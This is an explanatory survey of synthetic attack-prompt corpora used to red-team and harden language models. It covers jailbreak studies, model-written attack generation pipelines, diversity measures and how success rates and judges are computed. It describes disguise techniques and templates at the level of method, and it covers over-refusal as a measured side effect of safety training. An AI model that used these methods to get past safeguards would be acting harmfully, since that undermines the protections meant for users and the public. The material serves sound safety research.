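# Synthetic adversarial prompts in language model safety: their use in attack testing and defence, and the case for withholding them

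## What an attack prompt corpus is and who uses it

A synthetic corpus of attack prompts is a large collection of messages that a program or a language model has written or altered to make another language model misbehave. Language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. Developers and outside researchers send attack prompts to a model to find out where its safeguards fail, and they use the same prompts to train better safeguards. The corpus is dual use because a prompt that works for a tester will usually work for a criminal too. Researchers therefore disagree about whether to publish such prompts or the instructions that generate them.

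### Refusals and jailbreaks

After its initial training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a burglary. Developers train it further to refuse such requests. In one widely used method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's replies and their choices guide this further training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the version used at the AI company Anthropic. A person tried to provoke the model, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more harmful one. A second model, the preference model, learned from these choices to give more harmful replies lower scores. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model towards replies that score well. Because a model can appear harmless by refusing everything, the team also trained the preference model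 to reward helpfulness.

This training produces a learned tendency, not a coded list of forbidden topics, so a developer can only find out how far it extends beyond the training examples by testing the model. Many companies also add detectors, which are classifiers separate from the main model that flag harmful inputs or outputs.

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent, so measuring its effect means comparing the model's behaviour with and without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test suite from an industry consortium, separately measures how often a model gives a violating answer to a plain harmful request and how much worse it does when someone disguises that request.

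*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows why testers should also measure how often a model answers harmful requests without a jailbreak. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the sharers were amateurs, and 632 of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days, and some Discord users asked others not to spread a prompt to public sites, to avoid detection. The researchers then tested prompts from the 11 largest families on six models. On the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, the average attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer) was 0.685, and the best single prompt reached 0.998. The same model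 had a rate of 0.410 without any jailbreak, so the jailbreaks accounted for much less of the 0.685 than that figure alone would suggest. On some topics, including political lobbying, jailbreaks did worse than plain requests, and ChatGPT refused a request for campaign emails that it fulfilled when asked plainly. These results are for 2023 models and don't indicate the success rates of current ones.

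### The parts of an attack

The term "adversarial prompt" covers at least five different things. Suppose a company wants its chat model to refuse to forge documents, and a user wants a fake doctor's note to excuse a day off work.

| Term | Meaning | In the sick-note example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A plain statement of what the model should refuse to help with | The user asks for a forged note |
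| Attack technique | A way of rewording or framing a request so that a model is more likely to comply | Fictional framing |
| Attack prompt | The finished text that the user sends, with the technique applied | A message that asks for the note as a prop in a short story |
| Template | A reusable attack prompt with a slot for any harmful request | The same story set-up with a gap where the note was |
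| Generation prompt | An instruction that makes a language model write harmful requests, attack prompts or examples of misbehaviour | An instruction to invent fifty kinds of workplace forgery, or fifty stories that call for a note |

Terms vary from paper to paper. The MLCommons benchmark calls a harmful request a "seed prompt", while *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks models by how well they withstand attack, calls it an "attacker goal". The leaderboard calls an attack technique a "primitive". Some primitives contain the request and can be run as attacks by themselves. Others, such as a persona or a false appeal to authority, only strengthen an attack in which something else contains the request. Attackers usually combine several primitives.

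The relation between the parts is simple enough to write down. *Beyond Fixed and Dynamic Prompts* (2025) treats a template as a function $T$ that turns a harmful request $q$ into an attack prompt $p$:

$$p = T(q)$$

*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on resistance to jailbreaks, uses the same form for any disguise and adds a judge, the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. The judge compares the answer with $q$ and is never shown $p$, because the disguise may have changed the wording too much for anyone to match the answer to the original intent. In the sick-note case, the judge is given the plain request and so has to check whether the user got a forged note. A judge shown only the story prompt might count a story with no usable note as a success.

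A few templates and requests can produce a large corpus because each template can be combined with each request. Shen and colleagues report a test set of 107,250 samples, built from 390 questions and 55 templates. These combine into 21,450 distinct attack prompts, and the researchers sent each one five times. A malicious person could come up with almost everything in the 390 questions unaided. The templates are scarcer, and a generation prompt that reliably produced new ones would be scarcer still.

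### What counts as synthetic

A corpus is synthetic if a program or language model, rather than people, wrote or transformed its attack prompts. Much existing data combines human and machine writing.

If a person writes a plain request for a sick note and has a model turn it into a story, the resulting attack prompt is synthetic. The model wrote the wording that reaches the target, even though the original request came from a person.

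The test set in *Do Anything Now* is harder to classify. GPT-4 wrote the harmful questions, 30 for each of 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, and people checked them for relevance. The templates used to disguise the questions came from Reddit, Discord and the prompt-sharing sites. Under the definition, the set is synthetic, because a model wrote part of every prompt and joining the parts is a transformation. But the label would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether machine-written disguises work, because every disguise came from an online community.

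Real user attacks that a model has paraphrased also count. A paraphrase can succeed where its original fails, which is a good reason to treat it as a new prompt. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the collected jailbreaks succeeded less than a tenth of the time. When Shen and colleagues then changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.517. Changing 5% raised it to 0.778, and changing 10% raised it to 0.857.

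A single label for a whole corpus is less informative than knowing separately who supplied the requests, who supplied the techniques and who produced the final wording. Practitioners mix sources on purpose. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse such datasets. One interviewee used model-written prompts to cover many topics and human-written ones for subtlety and rare cases. Ten of the 22 reused existing collections, and with them the original makers' idea of what counts as harm. Size is also a poor guide to variety. One interviewee found that a popular dataset with more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings of the same few.

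### Red teams and blue teams

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours in "red team" and "blue team" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia's own forces and red ones for the enemy. The phrase "red team" is much newer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates its formal use by the US military to as early as the 1960s, in exercises where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) derives the colour red from the Soviet enemy. Both accounts may be right, since the Cold War gave the US military a second reason to use red for the enemy.

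Computer security adopted the practice in the 1980s when, according to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency set up teams to probe the security of classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver 97, a no-notice Defense Department exercise that included mock cyberattacks. Definitions from this period are fairly strict. *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate an adversary in order to improve the defence by showing what a successful attack would do and what works against it. The blue team defends the real system over a significant period, under rules that a neutral white team helps to enforce.

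*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed applying red teaming to AI, and listed as an open question whether such exercises could find most serious weaknesses or whether there were too many ways to attack. Few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

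The terms "red team" and "blue team" are used more loosely for language models. A red team is whoever attacks a model to find out where its safeguards fail, and it may consist entirely of software. A blue team is whoever builds and maintains the safeguards. There is seldom a referee, and often no separate teams. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China and found that the same people frequently ran the attacks and proposed the fixes. Where the roles were separate, office politics could interfere. One red teamer recalled managers who ordered an attack to stop: "They want the blue team to win." Of the 15 red teamers, 11 had high hopes for automated attack tools but did not rely on the ones available.

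People in the two roles want different things from the same corpus. A red team wants prompts that succeed in different ways, since a hundred versions of one trick reveal only one weakness. It has little further use for a prompt that fails. In Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study, 20 of the 22 practitioners described their work in roughly these terms, as a search through an enormous space of possible texts, and judged it by success rate, coverage and diversity.

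A blue team needs labelled prompts to train a detector. The training data should include failed attacks, which are still attacks, and harmless messages that resemble attacks. In the *Do Anything Now* collection, most jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. A detector that had seen role-play only in attacks could easily learn to flag role-play itself. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, would then be highest for people writing fiction. Red teams and attackers don't need the harmless messages.

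### From human-written to model-written attacks

At first, people wrote the attacks. Paid workers wrote the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset of 2021, about 5,000 conversations with chatbots, and Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released in 2022. This work is expensive, and its findings depend on what the writers think of. In 2016, Microsoft failed to anticipate that users would provoke its Twitter chatbot Tay into racist posts, and it took Tay down within 16 hours of its launch.

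*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, developed largely at the AI company DeepMind, that uses a language model to write the test questions. This "red" model writes a question $x$, the target model gives a reply $y$, and a classifier estimates $r(x, y)$, the probability that the reply is offensive. The target was a chatbot version of Gopher, DeepMind's model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Gopher also served as the red model. The classifier was a smaller Gopher that the team had trained on the human-written dialogues of 2021.

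The team compared four ways of getting questions out of the red model:

- **Zero-shot generation.** The red model continued a short, neutral opening, with no examples to imitate. This gave 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, drew an offensive reply.
- **Stochastic few-shot generation.** The researchers put five earlier questions in front of the red model as examples, and picked them with probability proportional to $e^{r/T}$, where $T = 1/10$. With that setting, a question whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.1. The new questions drew more offensive replies and stayed about as varied.
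- **Supervised learning.** The researchers trained the red model further on the zero-shot questions that had worked. It then succeeded about as often as with few-shot generation, but with less variety.
- **Reinforcement learning.** The red model earned a higher reward the more offensive the reply, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. With the weakest penalty over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply.

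The questions behind that last figure lacked variety, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The red model repeatedly asked the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because that question worked well. A slightly stronger penalty produced questions about as varied and effective as the ones people had written for the 2021 dataset. All four methods involved a trade-off between difficulty and variety, so a success rate alone is a poor measure of how good a set of test questions is.

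Machine and human testers also found different faults. The team listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that most strongly signalled offence, and 37 of them appeared nowhere in the human-written dataset. The human attackers asked blunter questions, 36% of which were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions. When the team replaced the offence classifier with other classifiers or simple pattern searches, the same method found 1,709 replies that repeated training text word for word and, out of 100,000 replies, 3,206 that gave out phone numbers.

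Perez and colleagues cautioned that if no question draws a harmful reply, this is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question the red model tends to write, and that model has its own biases. A flawed classifier can also miss whole categories of failure.

Most of these questions were small talk with no harmful request to disguise, and none were jailbreaks. The target's only protection was a hand-written introduction that set out how it should behave. The rates of 3.7% and 40% apply only to that chatbot. The procedure carried over more easily than the rates because it does not depend on the harm being rude language. The same three stages produce attack prompts when the red model is given a harmful request to disguise and the judge checks whether the target complied.

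## How language models are used to write attack prompts

Making a synthetic corpus takes up to seven steps. The makers choose categories of harm, collect or generate harmful requests in each, apply attack techniques to them, discard weak results, remove near-duplicates, label what remains, and add harmless messages that resemble attacks. Few projects do all seven. Red teams can leave out the harmless messages, and some methods have a model write the request with the attack technique already applied.

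### What can go wrong at each step

The categories limit the corpus, since nobody generates prompts for a harm that isn't on the list. Makers often start from a published taxonomy, but they still decide what matters. One practitioner Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed concentrated on illegal acts and ranked fake news about celebrities as less severe. Another was building a dataset about social stigmas and kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Some makers fix the categories before they start and can miss a harm that nobody expected. Others collect attacks and sort them afterwards, so the result depends on who sorts them.

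A language model can write hundreds of harmful requests from one generation prompt, but a model with strong safeguards may refuse, so teams tend to pick a permissive one. The requests are often generic, and repeated sampling keeps producing requests about the same few crimes.

Next, a model rewrites each request using one or more attack techniques. The rewrite can drift off the subject, so that a request for a forged sick note becomes a story about a kind doctor. It can also soften the request until any well-behaved model would answer it. In both cases the target model answers, and if the judge wrongly counts the answer as a successful attack, the attack success rate is inflated.

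Makers use filters to catch such prompts. Some filters are classifiers, so the corpus comes to reflect the classifier's definition of harm. Others keep only prompts that succeed against particular models, which fits the corpus to those models' weaknesses.

Near-duplicate prompts waste queries and give a common trick too much weight in the success rate. The people building a prompt set need a measure of similarity and a cut-off to remove them. If they choose either poorly, they throw out real variants or leave in rewordings.

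Labelling errors persist because other teams reuse the data. One interviewee deleted 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used test set, because the labels didn't match the interviewee's understanding of copyright. Another couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law at home differed from the law where the research took place.

Prompts that look like attacks but are meant to be harmless do little good if they are easy to tell from real attacks, and they do damage if some of them are actually harmful.

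### A small case: 500 requests, 317 kept

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) used a short version of this pipeline in *Jailbroken*, a study of why jailbreaks work. They had 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, and wanted to test their best attacks on a larger set that they hadn't seen while designing them. They called GPT-4 25 times to write this set, each time showing it the 32 requests in a new random order and asking for 20 more.

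| Stage | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes 20 requests in each of 25 calls | – | 500 |
| The researchers remove near-duplicates | 162 | 338 |
| They remove requests that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 answers without a jailbreak | 21 | 317 |

They measured similarity with TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which turns each request into a list of word weights. In its common form, the weight of word $t$ in request $d$ is

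$$w_{t,d} = \mathrm{tf}_{t,d} \cdot \log\frac{N}{n_t}$$

Here $\mathrm{tf}_{t,d}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the request, $N$ is the number of requests and $n_t$ is the number of requests that contain the word. A word that occurs in every request has a weight of zero, and a rare word has a high one. The similarity of two requests $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

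$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t w_{t,a}\,w_{t,b}}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,a}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t w_{t,b}^2}}$$

The score is 0 when two requests share no weighted words and 1 when they have the same words in the same proportions. Wei and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.3.

TF-IDF compares vocabulary, so it catches repeated wording but misses paraphrases. Suppose, for example, that 10 of the 500 requests contain "forge", that "doctor's", "note" and "signature" occur in 5 each, and that the remaining words are too common to count. "How do I forge a doctor's note?" and "How do I forge a doctor's signature?" then have a similarity of about 0.63, so one of them is removed, although they ask for different things. "How do I fake a medical certificate?" shares no rare word with either, so its similarity to both is 0 and it stays, although it asks for much the same thing as the first.

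Even so, this filter removed almost a third of GPT-4's output. Each call started from the same 32 examples and included none of the output from earlier calls.

The last filter removed only 21 requests, but it left a set that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused in full, so any harmful answer they gave under attack was due to the attack. The *Do Anything Now* questions don't allow that inference, because ChatGPT answered many of them without a jailbreak. The 317 remaining requests can't be used to find harmful requests that the two models answer without an attack, because Wei and colleagues had removed those. GPT-4 also both wrote requests for the set and was tested on it, so the set is missing any kind of harm that GPT-4 didn't produce or refused to write.

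### WildTeaming: techniques from people, wording from models

The 317 items are plain requests, and the researchers designed most of the disguises themselves. Jiang, Rao and colleagues instead collected techniques from people who had used chatbots without being told to break them (*WILDTEAMING at Scale*, 2024).

The researchers took single-turn exchanges that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They sent those prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the 16,854 that drew a harmful answer. After reading about 200 of them, the researchers defined 35 techniques. GPT-4 then identified the underlying request in each prompt of the whole set, and named and defined the techniques used to disguise it, including new ones. This produced 105,438 items, which the team grouped into 5,688 clusters with similar definitions.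 Fictional scenarios were the most common technique, at 15.5% of the total, followed by giving the model a personality, at 8.8%.

The count of 5,688 techniques depends on how specific GPT-4's definitions were and where the team set the cut-off for merging them. The number of techniques per prompt is easier to compare across sources. The chats averaged 6.3, against about 2 in the public safety-training datasets of the time. A sample of 666 prompts from the *Do Anything Now* collection averaged 6.6, so chatbot users' attacks were no more elaborate than the jailbreaks people shared online. The chats contained a far wider range of techniques, partly because there were many more chats than prompts in the sample.

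A model receives a plain request and a random selection of techniques, and rewrites the request as an attack prompt that uses them. One classifier then discards prompts that no longer match the request, and another discards prompts that are no longer dangerous. In a test against Vicuna, a small open model, the two filters left the success rate unchanged at 95.1% but cut the average number of attempts per success from 3.64 to 2.46.

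Jiang and colleagues used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of about 262,000 prompts paired with responses. It contains direct and disguised prompts, with harmful and harmless versions of both:

| | Direct | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50,050 | 82,728 |
| Harmless | 50,050 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk. Some of the harmless ones use alarming words innocently, as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would, and others discuss sensitive subjects without bad intent. The disguised prompts are rewrites of the direct ones, and each harmful rewrite combines two to seven techniques. Harmful prompts are paired with refusals and harmless ones with helpful replies.

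The team then trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 300,000 ordinary examples plus different parts of this data. The results show what each part contributes:

| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered | Disguised harmful requests answered | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
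| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

Training on direct requests gave little protection against disguised ones. Training only on harmful prompts, including disguised ones, gave the best resistance to disguised attacks, but the model then refused 136 of the 250 harmless prompts written in the same style, a problem called over-refusal. Every disguised prompt in its safety training had been harmful, so the model had learned to refuse because of the disguise itself. Adding harmless prompts in the same style to the training reduced these refusals to 4.

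The look-alikes had much less effect on the model's responses to direct requests. On XSTest, a separate collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the model refused 8.8% after training on all four types and 10.0% after training on the harmful ones alone. The model's general ability barely changed.

The two columns for disguised prompts overstate how well the method works, because the test prompts came from the same pipeline as the training data. The success rate of jailbreaks from the *Do Anything Now* collection fell from 66.0% to 14.0%, a large drop but smaller than those in the two columns. Adding 2,000 safety examples helped a good deal, but getting the right behaviour more than 95% of the time required up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary examples.

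### Why attacks become repetitive

A method that optimises only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it, as Perez and colleagues' red model did with its questions about being invisible. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons. First, reinforcement learning pushes the red model towards the questions that earn the highest reward, so its output becomes less random. Second, the usual objective doesn't reward new questions. A question that worked before earns the same reward each time it is repeated, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't depend on what the red model has already asked.

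The proposed remedy is to pay for novelty. If $R(y)$ scores how harmful the target's reply $y$ is, the red model $\pi$ learns to maximise an objective of roughly this form:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each $B_i(x)$ measures one kind of novelty in the question $x$, and $\lambda_i$ is its weight. The last term penalises drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The novelty reward for a question falls each time the red model repeats it, so the model has to try different ones. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), a later method in the same line, these rewards cover both meaning and n-grams, which are short runs of words. If the weights are too high, the model can get its reward by writing strange text that isn't an attack.

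Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Constitutional AI*, ran into the same problem when they trained a model to write toxic answers rather than attack prompts. When rewarded only for toxicity, the model kept returning to a few high-scoring themes, and it answered a request about a private photo album with a passage about viruses. The team traced this to a reward model that had become overconfident about which of two answers was worse. Limiting that confidence raised the diversity score by about 43%, and coherence rose from 2.82 to 3.24 on a five-point scale. Another language model gave the coherence scores, so their accuracy depends on its judgement.

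### How researchers measure variety

Most measures of variety first turn each prompt into a list of numbers. TF-IDF does this by counting words. Sentence embeddings use a neural network that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, so they can detect paraphrases that TF-IDF misses. The average distance between pairs of prompts then gives a variety score for the whole corpus.

Jiang and colleagues measured variety among successful attacks only, which is closer to what a red team needs. They allowed each method 30 attempts per request and counted two attacks as different if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. If $\mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$ is the share of requests for which a method finds at least $i$ different successful attacks, the score is the average for one to five attacks:

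$$\mathrm{ASR}^{\times 5}_{30} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{ASR}^{@i}_{30}$$

A method that finds exactly one successful attack for each request scores 100% for $i = 1$ and zero for the rest, which averages to 20%. AutoDAN, which evolves new attacks from human-written jailbreaks, came very close to this. It broke 89.3% of the requests on Vicuna but scored 19.4% for variety. PAIR, in which a language model revises an attack after seeing the target's reply, broke 94.3% and scored 59.5%. WildTeaming broke 93.1% and scored 88.1%. The three methods have similar ordinary success rates, but a developer who fixed the one weakness AutoDAN found for each request would learn almost nothing more from it.

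The distance between prompts is still only a proxy for how well they cover the range of harms, because prompts can differ widely in meaning and still come from a few fields. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports an average difference of 0.83 between the prompts in its harder dataset, on a scale where higher means more varied. The best of five earlier methods reached 0.67 and the worst 0.29. But 55% of the most successful prompts were supposedly asked by people in healthcare, construction or manufacturing.

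### Starting points for generation

AutoRed produces varied prompts by giving an attack model a description of an invented person, such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and having it write a harmful question from that person's point of view. It doesn't start from a fixed list of harmful requests because, its developers argue, rewritten requests stay close to the originals in meaning, however they are disguised. The developers first tested a small batch of prompts on six target models and scored each prompt by how many models answered harmfully. They then trained another model to predict this score from the prompt alone, so they didn't have to query all six targets for each new prompt.

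Prompts with low predicted scores went back to the attack model for rewriting. One round of rewriting 50,000 prompts that had scored zero produced only 618 with a score of five or six. The finished datasets contain 6,342 prompts that scored five and 820 that scored six.

Diao and colleagues also asked the models under test whether each prompt might lead to a harmful answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 flagged only 16% of the harder prompts. The researchers take this as a sign that the prompts hide their intent well. It could also mean that some of the prompts are ordinary professional questions, and that the automatic judge wrongly labelled the answers unsafe.

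Other methods start with a list and expand each item. In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023) built part of their AttaQ dataset in two steps. They took 94 offences from Wikipedia's page on crime and had a model name the actions involved in each, about eight on average. The model then wrote questions that someone planning each action might ask. Naming the actions turns a legal term into concrete situations, and the list included offences that people overlook, such as secession, which one of the researchers hadn't known was a crime.

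A list of crimes also leaves out acts that are wrong but not criminal. The two-step questions included many about violence and deception but missed subjects such as hiding an affair, which appeared among the human-written attacks in the same dataset. The human attacks covered varied subjects, with few prompts on each. They also drew slightly more harmful answers, although Kour and colleagues call the sources comparable overall. The comparison somewhat favours the human attacks because the team took them from conversations in which the attacker had already succeeded.

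Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, searches directly for varied prompts. It fills a grid of risk categories and attack styles, repeatedly altering existing prompts to find a better one for each cell. This guarantees some variety, but only across the styles someone thought to include. Jiang and colleagues give this limitation as a reason for collecting techniques from real users.

### Generation from incident reports and social context

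Two methods from 2026 generate prompts from records of real events. One of them, *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), produces new tests of safety, security and privacy because models now score close to 100% on some fixed tests and may have been trained on their questions. For safety, a model writes prompts based on entries in AIAAIC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI. Each prompt must pass checks that it belongs to the subject, that the source supports its label and that it is well made.

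The pipeline then removes prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95. From the rest, it favours prompts that are difficult, far from one another and far from existing tests, and above all those on which models disagree. If a share $p$ of the models handles a prompt safely, the measure of disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when half of them do and is zero when all succeed or all fail. A prompt that defeats every model can't be used to tell which one is safer, though it would still be useful to a blue team.

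Two people checked 200 of the safety prompts, and both agreed with the pipeline on 93.5% of them. Three separate runs ranked the models in nearly the same order. Five models that had scored at least 93% on fixed tests, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3, responded safely to fewer than 70% of the new prompts. Some of that drop is expected because the pipeline selects for difficulty, so the rankings are more informative than the scores. Rankings from fixed tests of refusal agreed fairly well with the new rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The overall safety ranking showed no agreement, which Deniz and colleagues attribute to 
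its combining refusal tests with tests for offensive language.

*NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates prompts that include social detail. A model at Google divides a subject such as self-harm into topics and subtopics, which experts review. A second model, trained on 2,576 expert-written examples, adds a finer third level. The system then searches for published reports on each topic, records the countries and groups they mention, and writes questions that combine these details.

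The team compared the results with those from human-written questions and from questions a model wrote without this preparation. The table gives average failure rates for four chat models.

| Source of the questions | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model, no preparation | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| People | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.8% | 16.5% |

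The weak results for unprepared generation are the most useful finding, since that method of making a corpus takes the least effort to use and copy. NodeSyn's advantage over people is less certain. The human text on self-harm came from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in online forums, so its writers weren't trying to make a chatbot fail. A language model also did the rating, and reviewers found errors in 60 of 700 sampled cases (8.6%), a rate larger than the gap between people and NodeSyn on medical advice. Rashid and colleagues add that the search step can still invent details, so a question may have less basis in fact than its labels suggest.

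### Why practitioners build or reuse datasets

Of the 22 practitioners in the interview study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 12 had built their own datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. Some of those who reused data had little choice because few datasets existed when they began. Others wanted to compare their results fairly with earlier papers, which requires using the same prompts. Fair comparison is a good reason to reuse data when testing a new attack method, but it also keeps old datasets in use after their gaps are well known.

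Those who built their own prompts mostly wanted them to suit a particular use. One said that the choice of data depends on the application, and that an insurance company's customer service agent needs its own kind of test. Four of the 22 had drawn on conversations between people and models. One ran jailbreaking competitions with set scenarios, another held sessions in Spanish and Basque, and others studied what users were already doing. They valued these conversations as authentic and rich in context, and three credited their variety to diverse participants, a range of tasks and inventive attempts. The competition organiser still cautioned that "you can never say this is representative".

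The interviews record what practitioners believe about human-written prompts but don't test it, and the measured comparisons are less clear-cut. In AttaQ, people wrote slightly more effective attacks than models did, while NodeSyn's questions did better than human-written ones that served another purpose. WildTeaming suggests a division of labour in which people supply the techniques and models use them to write prompts in large numbers. Collecting human data doesn't remove the need for machines. One competition produced more than 2 million chats, far more than its organisers could pay anyone to read, so they couldn't rely on people to decide which attacks had worked.

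Fifteen of the 22 people in the sample were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the study provides little evidence about how AI companies build their private collections. Nineteen worked on single-message attacks. None had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science, although one pointed out that it takes a specialist to judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

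## Testing a model with generated attacks

To test a model with a corpus, a red team sends it every attack prompt and has a judge mark the answers. The main result is usually the attack success rate. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, define it for a model $M$ and $n$ attack prompts as an average:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(q_i, M(p_i)\big)$$

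Here $p_i$ is an attack prompt, $q_i$ is the harmful request behind it and $M(p_i)$ is the model's answer. The judge's verdict $J$ is 1 if the answer fulfils the request and 0 if it doesn't.

This average gives a forged sick note the same weight as instructions for a nerve agent, and it leaves out how long the attacker needed. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that testers had jailbroken every leading model they tried, so all of those models would score 100%. But getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

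### What a low rate means

Suppose a red team sends 179 prompts, the size of one test set described below, and none succeeds. If each prompt has an independent chance $s$ of success, the probability of 179 failures in a row is $(1-s)^{179}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result can't rule out at the usual 95% confidence level:

$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/179} \approx 0.017$$

Even if all 179 prompts failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. For $n$ failures and no successes, this upper limit is approximately $3/n$, so a red team would need about 3,000 prompts without a single success to lower it to 0.1%. The limit applies only to prompts of the kind tested and assumes they are independent. If the 179 prompts were about 60 ideas in three wordings each, and the model treated all three wordings alike, the limit would rise to nearly 5%.

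Attackers can also try more than once. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

At the 1.7% that a clean run of 179 prompts can't rule out, it is over 80%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A 1% success rate could mean that every prompt works once in a hundred tries, or that one prompt in a hundred works every time. Resending a failed prompt helps only in the first case. A person who learns from each refusal may also have a better chance on the hundredth attempt than on the first.

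Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, reports that 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to about two dozen models in a November 2026 contest, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 participants, or 26%, ever succeeded. If each message had had an independent 2.8% chance of success, 94% of people who sent 100 messages would have succeeded at least once. Some participants probably gave up after a few messages, but the gap also suggests that successes cluster among skilled attackers. Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 1,000 messages if attempts were independent.

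### How the judge changes the figure

The judge that needs the least computation is a program that looks for stock phrases. The version of the test described in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* uses one to decide whether a model has refused. Such judges have become less reliable as models have changed how they refuse. Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, gave an example in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview. OpenAI now trains its models to respond to some harmful requests with a safe partial answer. A model asked how to build explosives may open with an offer to help, then give a list of licensed pyrotechnicians and a safety lecture. A judge that checks only the opening would count this as a successful attack. It would also miss a successful attack if the answer opened with an apology and then gave the dangerous details.

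FAR.AI's test, the *AI Security Leaderboard*, uses a language model to give each answer three scores from 0 to 1. They measure how fully the answer complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how many harmful details it contains from a list written for that request. An answer counts as a successful attack only if it scores at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance and at least 0.5 on the list. Raising any of these thresholds would lower the attack success rate even if the model stayed the same.

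To check the judge, FAR.AI's red teamers labelled 600 answers themselves. The judge agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of them. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, and it missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those error rates applied evenly to every test, a true success rate $s$ would produce a reported rate of

$$0.764\,s + 0.023\,(1-s)$$

| True success rate | Reported success rate |
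|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 39.4% |
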